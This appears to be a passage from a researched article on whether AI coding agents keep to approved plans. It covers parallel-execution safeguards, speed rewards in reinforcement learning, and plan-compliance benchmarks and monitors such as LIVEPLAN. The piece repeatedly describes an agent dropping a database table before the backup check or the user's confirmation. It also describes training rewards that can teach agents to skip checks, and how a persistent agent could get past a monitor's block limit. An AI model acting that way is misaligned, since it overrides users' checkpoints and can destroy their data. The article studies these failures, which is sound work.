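| E: update documentation | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| B: check the backup | A | 2 | 2 |
| C: user confirms | B | 3 | 3 |
| D: drop the table | C | 4 | 2 |

With the full declarations, E runs early and the chained steps stay in order. With the faulty declaration, GSD would still follow the declared order, but it would run the deletion alongside the check, one wave before the agent asks the user.

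GSD has several safeguards against planning mistakes, but they are designed for code. Before a wave starts, the main agent compares the lists of files that the plans will change. If two plans share a file, it runs that wave's plans one at a time and warns the user. B, which restores a backup elsewhere, and D, which drops a table, would pass this check because they need not change any of the same files. Before each later wave, GSD also checks that the plans connect properly to what earlier waves produced. D would pass this check too, because the backup file it needs exists.

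After the wave, GSD merges the subagents' work, builds the program and runs its tests. According to the instructions, agents reliably report passing their own checks even when merging their work creates failures. The tests might reveal that some program still reads the old table, but only after the table is gone.

The subagent on D might not notice the problem either. GSD instructs it to read its own plan and some general project files. GSD adds the summaries from earlier waves only if the model's context can hold at least 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). With a smaller context, the subagent could start D without having read what the check found, even if D was scheduled correctly.

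According to GSD's instructions, subagents can also interfere with each other during set-up, even when their tasks are independent. If the main agent launches several in a single message, they all try to create their own working copies of the code at once and collide over a lock on a configuration file in Git, the program that tracks versions of the code. GSD therefore launches them one at a time, then lets them run in parallel.

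A plain numbered list is slower, but it keeps steps apart even when nobody has written down why. *chore(skills): express parallel implementation tracks in /planner output*, a proposed change to a planning tool, would remove this safeguard. The tool had made every step wait for lower-numbered ones, which hid the work that people could do in parallel. The proposal keeps the numbers as labels but takes the order from a "Depends on" field. If somebody leaves a dependency out of that field, the numbering no longer prevents the dependent step from starting too early.

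### Training that scores the result

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the method, explains that the right path is often hard to demonstrate, while the final answer is easy to check, for example by running tests on a code patch. Because such a score applies to the whole run, it gives no direct information about which intermediate steps were useful (*VeriGate*, 2026).

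*VeriCUA* (2026) deals with a problem similar to the skipped backup check. It describes training a model to judge whether another agent has completed a task in a graphical program, which the judge can probe before reaching a verdict. Rewarding only correct verdicts would give the same score to a judge that checked and one that guessed correctly, so the researchers also made the reward depend on whether the judge had probed the program.

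Some developers also reward speed. Cursor trained its first Composer model to make efficient use of tools and to "maximize parallelism whenever possible". For a later model, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula for a penalty on long runs:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the text in the run, the number of tool calls and the number of turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. One more unit of x adds roughly (1 + kx)^(−q) to the penalty, so extra work is penalized most when a run is short. With k = 1 and q = 2, the formula reduces to x / (1 + x). Raising x from 1 to 2 then adds 0.17 to the penalty, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds less than 0.01. The penalty was meant to make the model quick on easy requests while still letting it reason at length about hard ones. Cursor found that the model learned to make several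 tool calls in parallel.

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, uses a similar incentive, a reward that falls as a run takes longer relative to a reference time, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. Raschka observes that this can favour parallel tool use when several independent actions are available. MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model averaged 22.8 minutes per task on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 31.3 minutes for M2.1. It credits the gain partly to better parallel tool calling.

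Such rewards could teach an agent to skip a time-consuming check. Suppose that finishing the database job scores 1, and that the time and extra calls needed to check the backup reduce the score by 0.03. If the scoring program tests only whether the table is gone and the documentation is correct, a run with the check scores 0.97 and a run without it scores 1, no matter how bad the backup is. Without a speed penalty, both runs would score 1, and nothing would teach the model to check.

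Suppose the program also tests the backup and gives 0 for a bad one, and that one backup in a hundred is bad. An agent that skips the check scores 0.99 on average. An agent that checks scores 0.97, even if checking always leads to a good backup. Checking raises the average score only if more than three backups in a hundred are bad. A user who would lose the only copy of the data should want the check even if bad backups were much rarer, but in training the loss is just one failed run.

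An agent that pauses could do even worse in training. If nobody answers when it stops at C, it never drops the table and fails the task. Some training does include a simulated user. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play the customer in customer-service tasks. Cursor penalises a model that creates to-do items and leaves them unfinished, which should discourage skipping. But the same penalty could discourage stopping, unless training makes an exception for items waiting for a person.

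Cursor's experience makes such unintended lessons plausible. During training, its model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal, and Cursor sometimes added rewards to correct these habits. This suggests developers could also notice and correct a habit of skipping checks if they looked for it. Composer 2's rewards covered coding style and communication as well as tests and speed.

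Not every reward favours short runs. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) describes one that adds 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, up to a total of 1. Under that rule, an extra check would raise the score of a short run, but so would any other valid call, and the order of the calls would not matter.

Rewarding the right steps directly is difficult. Modecrua and colleagues found that naively designed rewards for each turn reduced performance by up to 14 percentage points, and they had to recalibrate the rewards using data on which ones separated good runs from bad. *VeriGate* adds that when a trained model grades the steps, its grades can be biased, and the model in training can learn to exploit them.

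No published study has tested whether rewarding speed or final results makes agents break the order of an approved plan. A good test would train two copies of one model, one with a penalty for slowness and one without, and give both the same plans with checks and pauses. In related work, Liu and colleagues measured how agents fall back on workflows learned in training, but they studied finished models and could not vary the rewards.

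## An experiment with eight versions of one plan

Liu and colleagues could not retrain the models they studied, so they varied the plan. They gave four models eight versions of a plan for fixing software bugs and measured how closely each run followed its version. The final study covers 21,120 trajectories. An earlier version of the study covered 16,991, the figure given with the public data, Intelligent-CAT-Lab's *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents*.

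The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Devstral-small, a small coding model from the French company Mistral. All of them ran in SWE-agent, an open-source harness. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from public software projects. The standard plan had four phases:

- Navigation (N): find and read the relevant files.
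- Reproduction (R): write a new test that fails because of the bug.
- Patch (P): edit the code to fix the bug.
- Validation (V): run that test, and write others, to see whether the fix works.

| Version | What the plan asked for |
|---|---|
| Standard | N, R, P, V |
| No plan | Only the request to fix the issue |
| No reproduction | N, P, V |
| No validation | N, R, P |
| Existing tests added | Run the project's existing tests, then N, R, P, V, then run the existing tests again |
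| Summary added | N, R, P, V, then summarise the changes |
| Reordered | N, P, R, V |
| Reminded | N, R, P, V, with the plan repeated every five steps |

SWE-agent puts the plan in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives at the start of a run, and does nothing to enforce it. No user approved the plan, and it included no checkpoint where the model had to pause. The experiment can therefore show whether a model keeps to a stated order, but not whether it would stop at a checkpoint or take more care over a plan that a user had approved. The order of the steps also mattered more for the quality of the fix than for the safety of anyone's data. An agent that patches before it has reproduced the bug may fix the wrong thing, but the developers can discard the patch.

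### How the scores work

The researchers used software that labels each action with a letter for its phase, which turns a trajectory into a string. In one successful run, DeepSeek-R1 read the buggy file, wrote and ran a test, edited the file, tested the edit more thoroughly, then edited and tested once more. The string for that run is NRRPVVVPV.

Three scores compare the string with the plan. If the plan has m phases, they are:

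- Phase score: the number of planned phases that occur at least once, divided by m.
- Order score: L / m, where L is the largest number of planned phases whose first occurrences follow the planned order.
- Extras score: m / (m + x), where x is the number of kinds of activity that are not in the plan.

The overall score, which Liu and colleagues call plan compliance, is the geometric mean of the three:

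overall = (phase score × order score × extras score)^(1/3)

To find L, list the step at which each phase first occurred, in the order of the plan. L is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, meaning the longest series of rising numbers that remains after crossing some out. In another of the study's examples, the agent spent steps 1 to 4 on reproduction and steps 5 to 7 on navigation, first tried to edit the code at step 8, and first validated at step 10. In the order N, R, P, V, the first occurrences are 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, so L is 3 and the order score is 3/4 = 0.75. The run contained all four phases and nothing else, so its overall score is the cube root of 0.75, about 0.91, though the agent did not resolve the issue.

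A third agent read files for three steps, edited the code and submitted the patch without any testing. Two of the four phases are missing, so the phase score is 0.5. The order score is also 0.5 because its formula divides by the number of planned phases, including the missing ones. The table adds two invented runs for comparison.

| Run | Phase | Order | Extras | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four phases in order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
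| The same, plus the project's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Reproduction before navigation | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Reproduction skipped | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Reproduction and validation skipped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

Skipping a phase lowers two of the scores, while misplacing one lowers only the order score. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to reordering, since an agent that runs some useful extra tests gets almost the same overall score as one that starts in the wrong place. The gap between the phase score and the order score is more informative. If the two are equal, the phases the agent carried out were in the planned order.

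Returning to a phase does not lower the score, which is reasonable because a bug often takes several attempts to fix. But since only the first occurrence of each phase counts, a run that ended with a second, untested patch would also score 1.

### Two changes with the same score

Liu and colleagues suggest that others could apply the measure outside bug fixing by defining new phases. The plan for the database job is to back up the database (A), check the backup (B), get the user's confirmation (C), drop the table (D) and update the documentation (E).

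| What the agent does | First occurrences of A, B, C, D, E | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| E A B C D | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 0.8 |
| D A B C E | 2, 3, 4, 1, 5 | 0.8 |

The agent in the second row updates the documentation early, which puts no data at risk. The agent in the third row drops the table before backing up the database, so the backup doesn't contain the table. In both cases, four of the five steps are in the planned order relative to one another, so L is 4. Both runs have an overall score of about 0.93.

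Of the 120 possible orders, 16 have an order score of 0.8. Four of those are safe because they only move E, and the other 12 are unsafe because they break the chain from A to D. Accepting runs that score at least 0.8 would let in those 12 unsafe orders, while requiring a perfect score would exclude the four safe ones. No threshold separates the safe orders from the unsafe ones, because the formula gives vital and incidental constraints the same weight.

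The formula also doesn't measure results. Suppose an agent backs up the database, checks the backup, overwrites it with a second backup that it doesn't check, gets the user's confirmation, drops the table and updates the documentation. The first occurrence of each step is in order, so the run scores 1, although nobody has checked the only remaining copy of the table.

These weaknesses matter less for the study's purpose of comparing average behaviour over thousands of runs. Liu and colleagues advise against trying to maximise compliance, because an agent can have good reasons to adapt a plan.

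### The phases that agents skipped

Under the standard plan, the agents skipped phases much more often than they reordered them. The three separate scores in the table are averages over the SWE-bench Verified runs that solved the issue.

| Model | Issues solved | Phase | Order | Extras | Overall, solved | Overall, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
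| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Devstral-small did nearly everything in the planned order. It lost marks mainly because it also ran the project's existing tests, a sensible precaution that the standard plan doesn't include. The other three models tended to skip the reproduction phase. GPT-5 mini's phase and order scores are equal, so it left phases out but kept the rest in order.

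Both DeepSeek models often wrote a reproduction test before looking through the code. Their order scores are 0.04 to 0.05 below their phase scores. One misplaced phase lowers a run's order score by 0.25, so a gap of that size would arise if about one run in five or six had a misplaced phase.

Liu and colleagues describe GPT-5 mini as adapting to difficulty, skipping reproduction on easy issues and following the plan more closely on hard ones. Its average phase score of 0.85 on the hard issues it solved fits that description. On the hard issues it failed to solve, the average was only 0.62, lower than on the easy ones. The averages don't establish whether following the plan helped it solve hard issues or whether it followed the plan more closely when the work was already going well.

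The same problem affects the link between following the plan and succeeding. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 had significantly higher overall scores in the runs that solved the issue. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference, and GPT-5 mini tended to score slightly lower in those runs. The significant differences are small, and a run that goes badly may end before it reaches validation, which would lower its score even if skipping validation didn't cause the failure.

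Removing the plan gives better evidence because the researchers controlled that change. All four models solved fewer issues without it. The loss was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and largest for DeepSeek-R1. The plan therefore helped even models that followed it loosely.

It did not help on every issue. Without a plan, each model solved between 11 and 34 issues that it had failed with one. Some of this was luck. When Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, Devstral-small had the same outcome every time on only 308 of the 500 issues, and GPT-5 mini on 401. Counting only issues with consistent outcomes reduced the gains to between 4 and 16 per model. (Some luck may remain, since a model can fail three times on an issue that it would solve one time in ten.)

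In the cases the researchers inspected, the model following the plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. The researchers call this alarming because a model that can fix a bug without investigating it may have seen the fix in training.

### Habits that outlasted the plan

Without a plan, Devstral-small still went through navigation, reproduction, patch and validation in most runs. GPT-5 mini followed a similar path but often skipped reproduction. The DeepSeek models mostly found a likely place for the bug, patched it and stopped.

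When the researchers removed only the reproduction phase from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still wrote reproduction tests, though less consistently than with no plan. The DeepSeek models, which had no habit of writing these tests, almost entirely dropped the phase.

The reordered plan is the most direct test of whether a model will follow an unfamiliar order. In this plan, the agent should patch the code straight after navigation and write the reproduction test afterwards. In the runs where Devstral-small solved the issue, its phase score was 0.99 and its order score was 0.75. Keeping to the old order in every run would have put one phase in four out of place and produced the same order score. The model therefore appears to have reproduced the bug before patching in nearly every one of these runs, contrary to the plan.

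Devstral-small did something similar with the plan that added the project's existing tests. That plan put the tests first, but the model looked through the code before running them. Its order score was 0.18 below its phase score, close to the one-sixth gap that a single misplaced phase produces in a six-phase plan. GPT-5 mini usually ran the tests first.

Liu and colleagues interpret the result for the reordered plan as agents choosing effective workflows over the prescribed order, which may be too generous. The familiar order was probably also the better one, so an agent that judged reproduction worth doing first would behave exactly like one repeating a trained routine. A plan in which the unfamiliar order was clearly right would be a better test.

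A fixed habit can be useful or dangerous. A model that always backs up before deleting would do so even if the user's plan had those steps in the wrong order, but one that always cleans up old files before starting work might do so before the backup.

DeepSeek-V3 often patched straight after navigation, as the reordered plan specified. But it also did this with no plan, so its behaviour is weak evidence that it was following the instruction. The number of issues it solved rose from 191 to 196, and its success rate on the issues with consistent outcomes barely changed, from 38.3% to 38%.

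The labels may also distort its scores. Both reproduction and validation can involve writing new tests, and a test written after the patch looks more like validation. An agent that followed the reordered plan could therefore appear to have skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3's phase score in solved runs was 0.67 under this plan, compared with 0.79 under the standard one, and it is unclear from the scores alone how much of that drop is real. Devstral-small's result doesn't have this problem because the model wrote its tests before the patch.

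### Where the habits may come from

The experiment shows that the habits exist, but it is an inference that they came from training. Work outside the study gives this inference some support for Devstral-small. *Devstral* (Rozière, Neubig and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on recorded runs from OpenHands, another open-source harness. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) includes a workflow that follows OpenHands' prompt for SWE-bench. One phase of that workflow calls for the agent to write a script that reproduces the issue "before implementing any fix".

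If the training runs used a similar prompt, Devstral-small would have seen many examples of reproducing a bug and then patching it. This is plausible but unproven, because *Devstral* doesn't give the training prompt. The paper also covers the versions from mid-2025, while Liu and colleagues tested one from December 2025.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) offers broader evidence that models have difficulty acting against their training. The benchmark uses instructions that reverse common conventions, such as writing code without comments or giving advice without bullet points. On the English questions, a version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.6 out of 100, DeepSeek-R1 scored 50, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 75.7. None of the benchmark's eight categories concerns the order of steps. Despite its low score, DeepSeek-V3 did not do similarly badly on the reordered plan, which was close to its usual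 behaviour. How well a model follows an unusual order may depend less on how well it follows instructions in general than on whether the order conflicts with what it usually does.

Liu and colleagues also suspect that DeepSeek-R1's training favoured short-term reward, but they did not test this. The model's results are hard to use for any question about order because, under several of the changed plans, it wrote tool calls as ordinary text, which SWE-agent could not run. This happened on 349 issues when the plan left out reproduction and on 413 when the plan only added a summary at the end. Many of those runs ended early.

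These failures also weaken the evidence for the study's finding that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. DeepSeek-R1 had some of the largest losses, partly because of broken tool calls. GPT-5 mini's results are better evidence for the finding. The model did much worse when the plan left out validation, probably because it normally uses validation to catch a bad patch and try again.

### Reminding the agent of the plan

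Liu and colleagues suspected that a plan loses influence as a run gets longer, and tested this by reinserting the standard plan every five steps. They report that success rates improved across the models, including when they counted only issues with consistent outcomes.

Adherence changed much less. DeepSeek-V3's overall score rose by 0.02, to 0.85 in solved runs and 0.83 in unsolved ones. The scores for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini hardly changed. DeepSeek-R1's average in unsolved runs fell from 0.72 to 0.42, although the researchers describe its adherence as similar.

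If reminders helped mainly by restoring skipped phases, the scores should have risen more. They may instead have helped by bringing the agent back to the repair. Liu and colleagues mention that reminders kept agents from wandering into unrelated folders, which would help solve issues without changing which phases occurred. Reminders also didn't make GPT-5 mini reproduce bugs more often, so forgetting the plan is unlikely to be why it skipped that phase.

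A fixed interval may not be the best timing for reminders. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OPENDEV, a harness that inserts a short reminder just before the point where the agent would otherwise go wrong. Repeating the whole system prompt every few turns includes instructions the agent doesn't need yet. In early experiments, models complied noticeably more often when the reminder came as a user message than as a system message. In the database job, such a reminder would arrive just before D and might read "drop the table only if the backup passed its check and the user has confirmed", though the model could still ignore it.

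After the eight-plan study, the same group tested a system called LIVEPLAN, which applies fixed rules to each action before the agent carries it out (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026, *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*). The rules detect problems such as patching before finding the bug, submitting without validation, or repeating the same action. When an action triggers a rule, the agent gets either standard advice or a suggestion from a stronger model. For comparison, the researchers also had the stronger model give advice every five steps, whether or not anything was wrong.

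| Model | Without help | Advice every five steps | LIVEPLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

The percentages are success rates on the Python issues in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Scheduled advice was sometimes wrong. In one run, DeepSeek-V3 had just opened the file at the location of the bug when the adviser told it to keep looking. The adviser suggested a patch five steps later, but the agent had already decided to stop.

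LIVEPLAN also raised adherence, mostly by getting agents to complete more phases and do them in order. But the comparison doesn't directly test plan reminders, because the scheduled adviser wrote new suggestions each time instead of repeating a fixed plan. LIVEPLAN can block a serious departure up to five times in a row, after which the agent may proceed. That limit is reasonable for an untested patch, but it wouldn't stop a persistent agent from dropping a database table.

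### Harder issues and newer models

Liu and colleagues repeated the eight-plan experiment on SWE-bench Pro, whose makers tried to avoid code that models had probably seen in training. Plan adherence was 13% lower on average. Agents gave up on reproduction tests early and relied more on the project's existing tests. The DeepSeek models often alternated between navigation and patching without reaching validation.

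The researchers offer two explanations, that the issues are harder and that the models are less likely to have memorised them. The benchmarks differ in both respects, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. The comparison also uses only 31 issues, which the researchers selected from 266 because at least one of the models could solve them with the standard plan.

All four models are well behind those of late 2026, so their exact scores are probably a poor guide to current agents. The LIVEPLAN tests give some idea of how much a newer model can differ. On SWE-bench Pro, the monitor detected violations of its rules about skipped phases on 80.7% of issues with DeepSeek-V3, but on only 1.9% with MiniMax-M2.5. Those rules cover missing navigation, patches and validation, but not missing reproduction, the phase that agents skipped most in the eight-plan experiment.

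Newer models still differ widely in how often they write tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran six models on SWE-bench Verified in a simple harness that recommended testing but did not require it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote at least one new test on 83% of the issues and solved 74.4% of all issues, while GPT-5.2 wrote new tests on 0.6% and solved 71.8%. Changing four models' prompts to encourage or discourage writing tests had little effect on success rates, but sometimes changed the cost of the runs a lot.

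This partly conflicts with the finding that plans without a reproduction step led to fewer solved issues. The harness and models were different, and Chen and colleagues counted all new test files, not only those that reproduced the bug. Stronger models may also need such tests less. But the benchmark scores only the finished patch. The Cursor user wanted to know whether a bug occurred on their own machine before the agent fixed it, and a correct patch would not have shown that.

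## Benchmarks that check the process as well as the result

Liu and colleagues wrote the plans their agents were supposed to follow. In most products the agent writes its own plan, and it might follow that more closely than somebody else's. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this with three models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, from two benchmarks on using websites (Mind2Web and WebArena), and from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores.

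The researchers compared three ways of working. In one, the agent had no plan and chose its actions one at a time. In another, the model wrote a plan, and the same step-by-step loop received it as text in the context, much as a coding agent receives an approved plan. In the third, a separate program called an executor ran the plan in a fixed pattern. There were four executors:

- Predefined: it works through a complete list of steps and never changes the list.
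- Sequential: it does one step at a time and may rewrite the remaining steps after each result.
- Hierarchical: it splits the task into subgoals and hands them to workers.
- Search: it runs up to four rival plans, each from a fresh start, and keeps the run that a model acting as judge rates highest.

No user approved any of the plans, so the experiment concerns plans that agents had announced, not plans that they had agreed with someone.

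### What counts as keeping the order

Oota and colleagues used a rule-based checker to score the agents that had the plan only as text. The checker discards any line of the plan that doesn't call for an action, then tries to match every remaining step to an action in the trajectory. A run passes only if all the steps match in the declared order. Extra actions are allowed, so an agent that has to look for a mug on a second countertop can still pass.

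A run can fail even if its steps are in order, because the agent must also complete every step within the experiment's limit of 24 actions. The pass rate therefore doesn't show how many agents reordered steps and how many skipped some or ran out of actions.

Like the order score in the eight-plan experiment, the rule gives harmless and dangerous reorderings the same result. It would even pass some dangerous runs. Suppose the agent backs up the database (A), immediately drops the table (D), then checks the backup (B), gets the user's confirmation (C), runs the drop command again (D) and updates the documentation (E). This run would pass because A D B C D E contains A B C D E in order, with one extra action. Liu and colleagues' order score would drop to 0.8 because it counts only first occurrences. The checker also doesn't test whether an action worked, so a failed restore could count as step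 B.

The table shows how many runs passed when the agent had the plan as text.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

In their abstract, Oota and colleagues give a range of 22–45% for three of the benchmarks, but this excludes Gemma's 12.1% on the coding tasks. Their figures for WebArena also conflict. In the text, 65.6–69.1% of runs pass and plans average 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but in the table, 42.2–67.9% pass and plans average 5.1 to 6.7 steps. The figures above come from the table, which gives a result for each model.

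### Longer plans

On SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate fell as plans got longer.

| Steps in the plan | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 33.4% | 47.9% | 33.3% |
| 4–5 | 25.6% | 22.3% | 13.3% |
| 6–7 | 15.5% | 13.6% | 4.1% |
| 8–10 | 21.2% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| More than 10 | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

An all-or-nothing score falls as plans get longer even if the risk of a slip at each step stays the same, so lower scores on long plans don't by themselves show that agents lose track of them. A nine-step plan is like three three-step plans in a row. If Qwen3.6 gets through three steps 47.9% of the time, a constant risk per step predicts that it will get through nine steps 0.479³ = 11% of the time. Its measured score on plans of eight to ten steps was lower, at 5.9%. For the other two models, the same calculation predicts about 4%, and both did better than that, although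 DeepSeek-V4's 21.2% varied widely between repeated runs. The results therefore don't clearly show that agents become more likely to slip at each step as plans get longer. But the chance of at least one departure still grows with every step, which is a problem for a user whose plan has ten steps that all matter.

Some of the failures may not be departures from the plan. A model that declares a sequential plan can revise it as results come in, but the checker compares the run with the original version. DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 declared sequential plans in nearly half of their scored SWE-bench runs, and 23.0% and 21.4% of those passed. The pass rates were still low, at 29.6% and 28.2%, when they declared a predefined plan, which commits the agent to a fixed list of steps. Those runs are the study's closest equivalent to following an approved plan on a coding task.

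### Two people and a checker

Deciding whether an agent kept to a plan is harder than it sounds. Oota and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the ALFWorld runs independently, and they agreed on 71. Some of that agreement was luck, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55% of the runs, so kappa was about (0.71 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or 0.35. Kappa was 0.31 between the checker and one of the two people, and 0.34 between the checker and the other.

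The researchers take this as a sign that the checker disagrees with people about as much as people disagree with each other. That's fair, but it also means there is no reliable answer to compare the checker with. Plan steps like "restore the backup" and "drop the table" should be easier to judge than "look around and identify the location of a pillow", which is open to interpretation.

The comparison with human judgement also covered only household chores. Each benchmark has its own matching rules, so the researchers did not check the rules behind the coding figures in this way. A pass rate of 25% on SWE-bench is good evidence that agents often don't carry out their declared plans in full and in order, but it is weak evidence for the exact rate.

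### The gain from 48% to 92%

Oota and colleagues report in their abstract that agents did better when the matching executor ran the plan. On ALFWorld the success rate nearly doubled, from 48% to 92%, while on SWE-bench Verified it rose from 36% to 44%. The results for each executor suggest that these gains are not strong evidence for enforcing a plan's order.

| Tasks and model | No plan | Plan as text | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
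|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 53.5% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 66.2% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4 | 11.2% | 15.3% | 51.5% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 49.5% |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 17.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% | 23.9% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| SWE-bench, Gemma-4 | 12.7% | 12.6% | 24.7% | 17.0% | 29.0% | 21.1% |

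The 92% figure is for the search executor, which made an average of 3.3 attempts per task with DeepSeek-V4 and kept the one that looked best. To measure the effect of the extra attempts, the researchers ran the agent without a plan three times and had the same judge choose a run. Success rose from 44.0% to 52.6%, and would have reached only 60.0% even if the judge had always picked a successful run when there was one. Repetition therefore explains only part of the gain, and trying several different plans probably explains more.

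Search considers alternative plans rather than keeping to one, so Oota and colleagues don't apply their measure of order to it. It also needs an environment that can be reset between attempts, which is possible with a simulated kitchen but not with a production database.

The predefined executor most resembles carrying out an approved list. With DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, it scored 7.6 percentage points higher than giving the model the plan as text. On SWE-bench the gain was 1.2 points, less than the variation between repeated runs, and the executor did slightly worse than having no plan. On WebArena it lowered the same model's success from 47.2% to 37.2%, perhaps because a fixed list can't adapt to what a web page contains. With Gemma-4, a weaker model, it more than tripled success on ALFWorld and nearly doubled it on SWE-bench, so weaker models may benefit much more from being led through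 their steps.

The executors were also held to an easier standard on order, because the researchers count them as keeping the order by design and don't run the checker on them. On SWE-bench, though, the predefined executor with DeepSeek-V4 completed an average of 1.4 out of 4.8 planned steps and finished the whole plan in 1% of runs. Almost all of its runs would fail under the rule for the other agents, which requires every step.

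Skipping a step and stopping early have very different consequences for safety. An agent that skips the check and goes on to the deletion may lose the database table, whereas an executor that stops after the backup leaves it in place. Success rates and the pass rate don't distinguish between these cases, so enforcing the order could have a larger benefit than the modest gains in the results table, or a different kind of benefit.

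### Order rules in a developer's instructions

Software developers often say how a job should be done as well as what the result should be. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from such instructions, and it comes closer than the others to testing order constraints in coding. Its 358 tasks come from real software projects, and each has requirements such as reproducing a bug before fixing it, editing only certain files, or adding a test before reporting that the work is complete.

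Some requirements are independent, and others are linked by one of three types of relation. An AND relation requires the agent to meet both requirements. A THEN relation requires the agent to meet both in the right order, so an agent that reaches the correct end state in the wrong order fails. A PRIORITY relation covers two conflicting requirements, and the agent passes if it upholds the more important one. Rules and language models check both the final code and the trajectory.

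Zhu and colleagues tested 19 combinations of model and harness. The best, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness, met 70.1% of the single requirements and 63.7% of the relations, and it met every requirement on 19.0% of the tasks. Each task had about eight single requirements, so if failures had been spread evenly, only about 6% of tasks would have had no failures. Some tasks must therefore be much harder to comply with than others.

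The researchers report that failures concentrate in workflow order, tool use, and reporting. The 63.7% pools all three types of relation, so it doesn't measure order alone. A THEN relation also fails if the agent leaves out one of its two steps, so, like the checker for declared plans, it doesn't separate skipping from reordering.

Adding order requirements raised the share of completed tasks by an average of 0.7 percentage points across the 14 combinations that the researchers ran with and without them, though some systems completed more tasks and others fewer. The researchers acknowledge that the agents may have kept up their completion rates partly by ignoring the requirements, so the result doesn't show that agents can obey them without completing fewer tasks.

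### Order rules in a manual

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) takes its rules from written procedures. In one example, a manual for buying office hardware requires the agent to check the inventory before assigning someone to fetch an item from the warehouse, and forbids a purchase order if the item is in stock. The benchmark has 285 tasks in six domains, which include airline customer service and cabin safety but not coding.

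Each check requires or forbids a tool call, or requires one call to come before or after another, so a program can apply it exactly, without a model's judgment. However, a language model wrote the checks and could have misread the manual. Anand and colleagues therefore had the model separately write a formal description of the procedure, then used a logic solver to search for sequences of up to 16 calls that satisfied either the checks or the description but violated the other. They repaired or discarded tasks with such conflicts. Of 703 generated tasks, 285 remained after this step and a final inspection by hand. The researchers name SOP-Bench, which uses industrial operating procedures, as the most similar earlier benchmark, but it needed far more human work.

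Six models attempted every task five times, and none followed the procedures consistently. In 76% of the 10,895 failed checks, the agent never made a required call or never made the call that a before-or-after rule referred to. Calls made in the wrong order can therefore account for at most 24% of the failures. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in coding, where agents skipped phases much more often than they reordered them.

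Anand and colleagues also counted premature writes, in which an agent uses a tool that changes something before using any tool that reads. They describe this as typical of weaker models. A version of Qwen3.6 never did it in the airline and retail tasks, where it also performed best of the six models. The researchers think its training may have taught it to read first, but they didn't test this.

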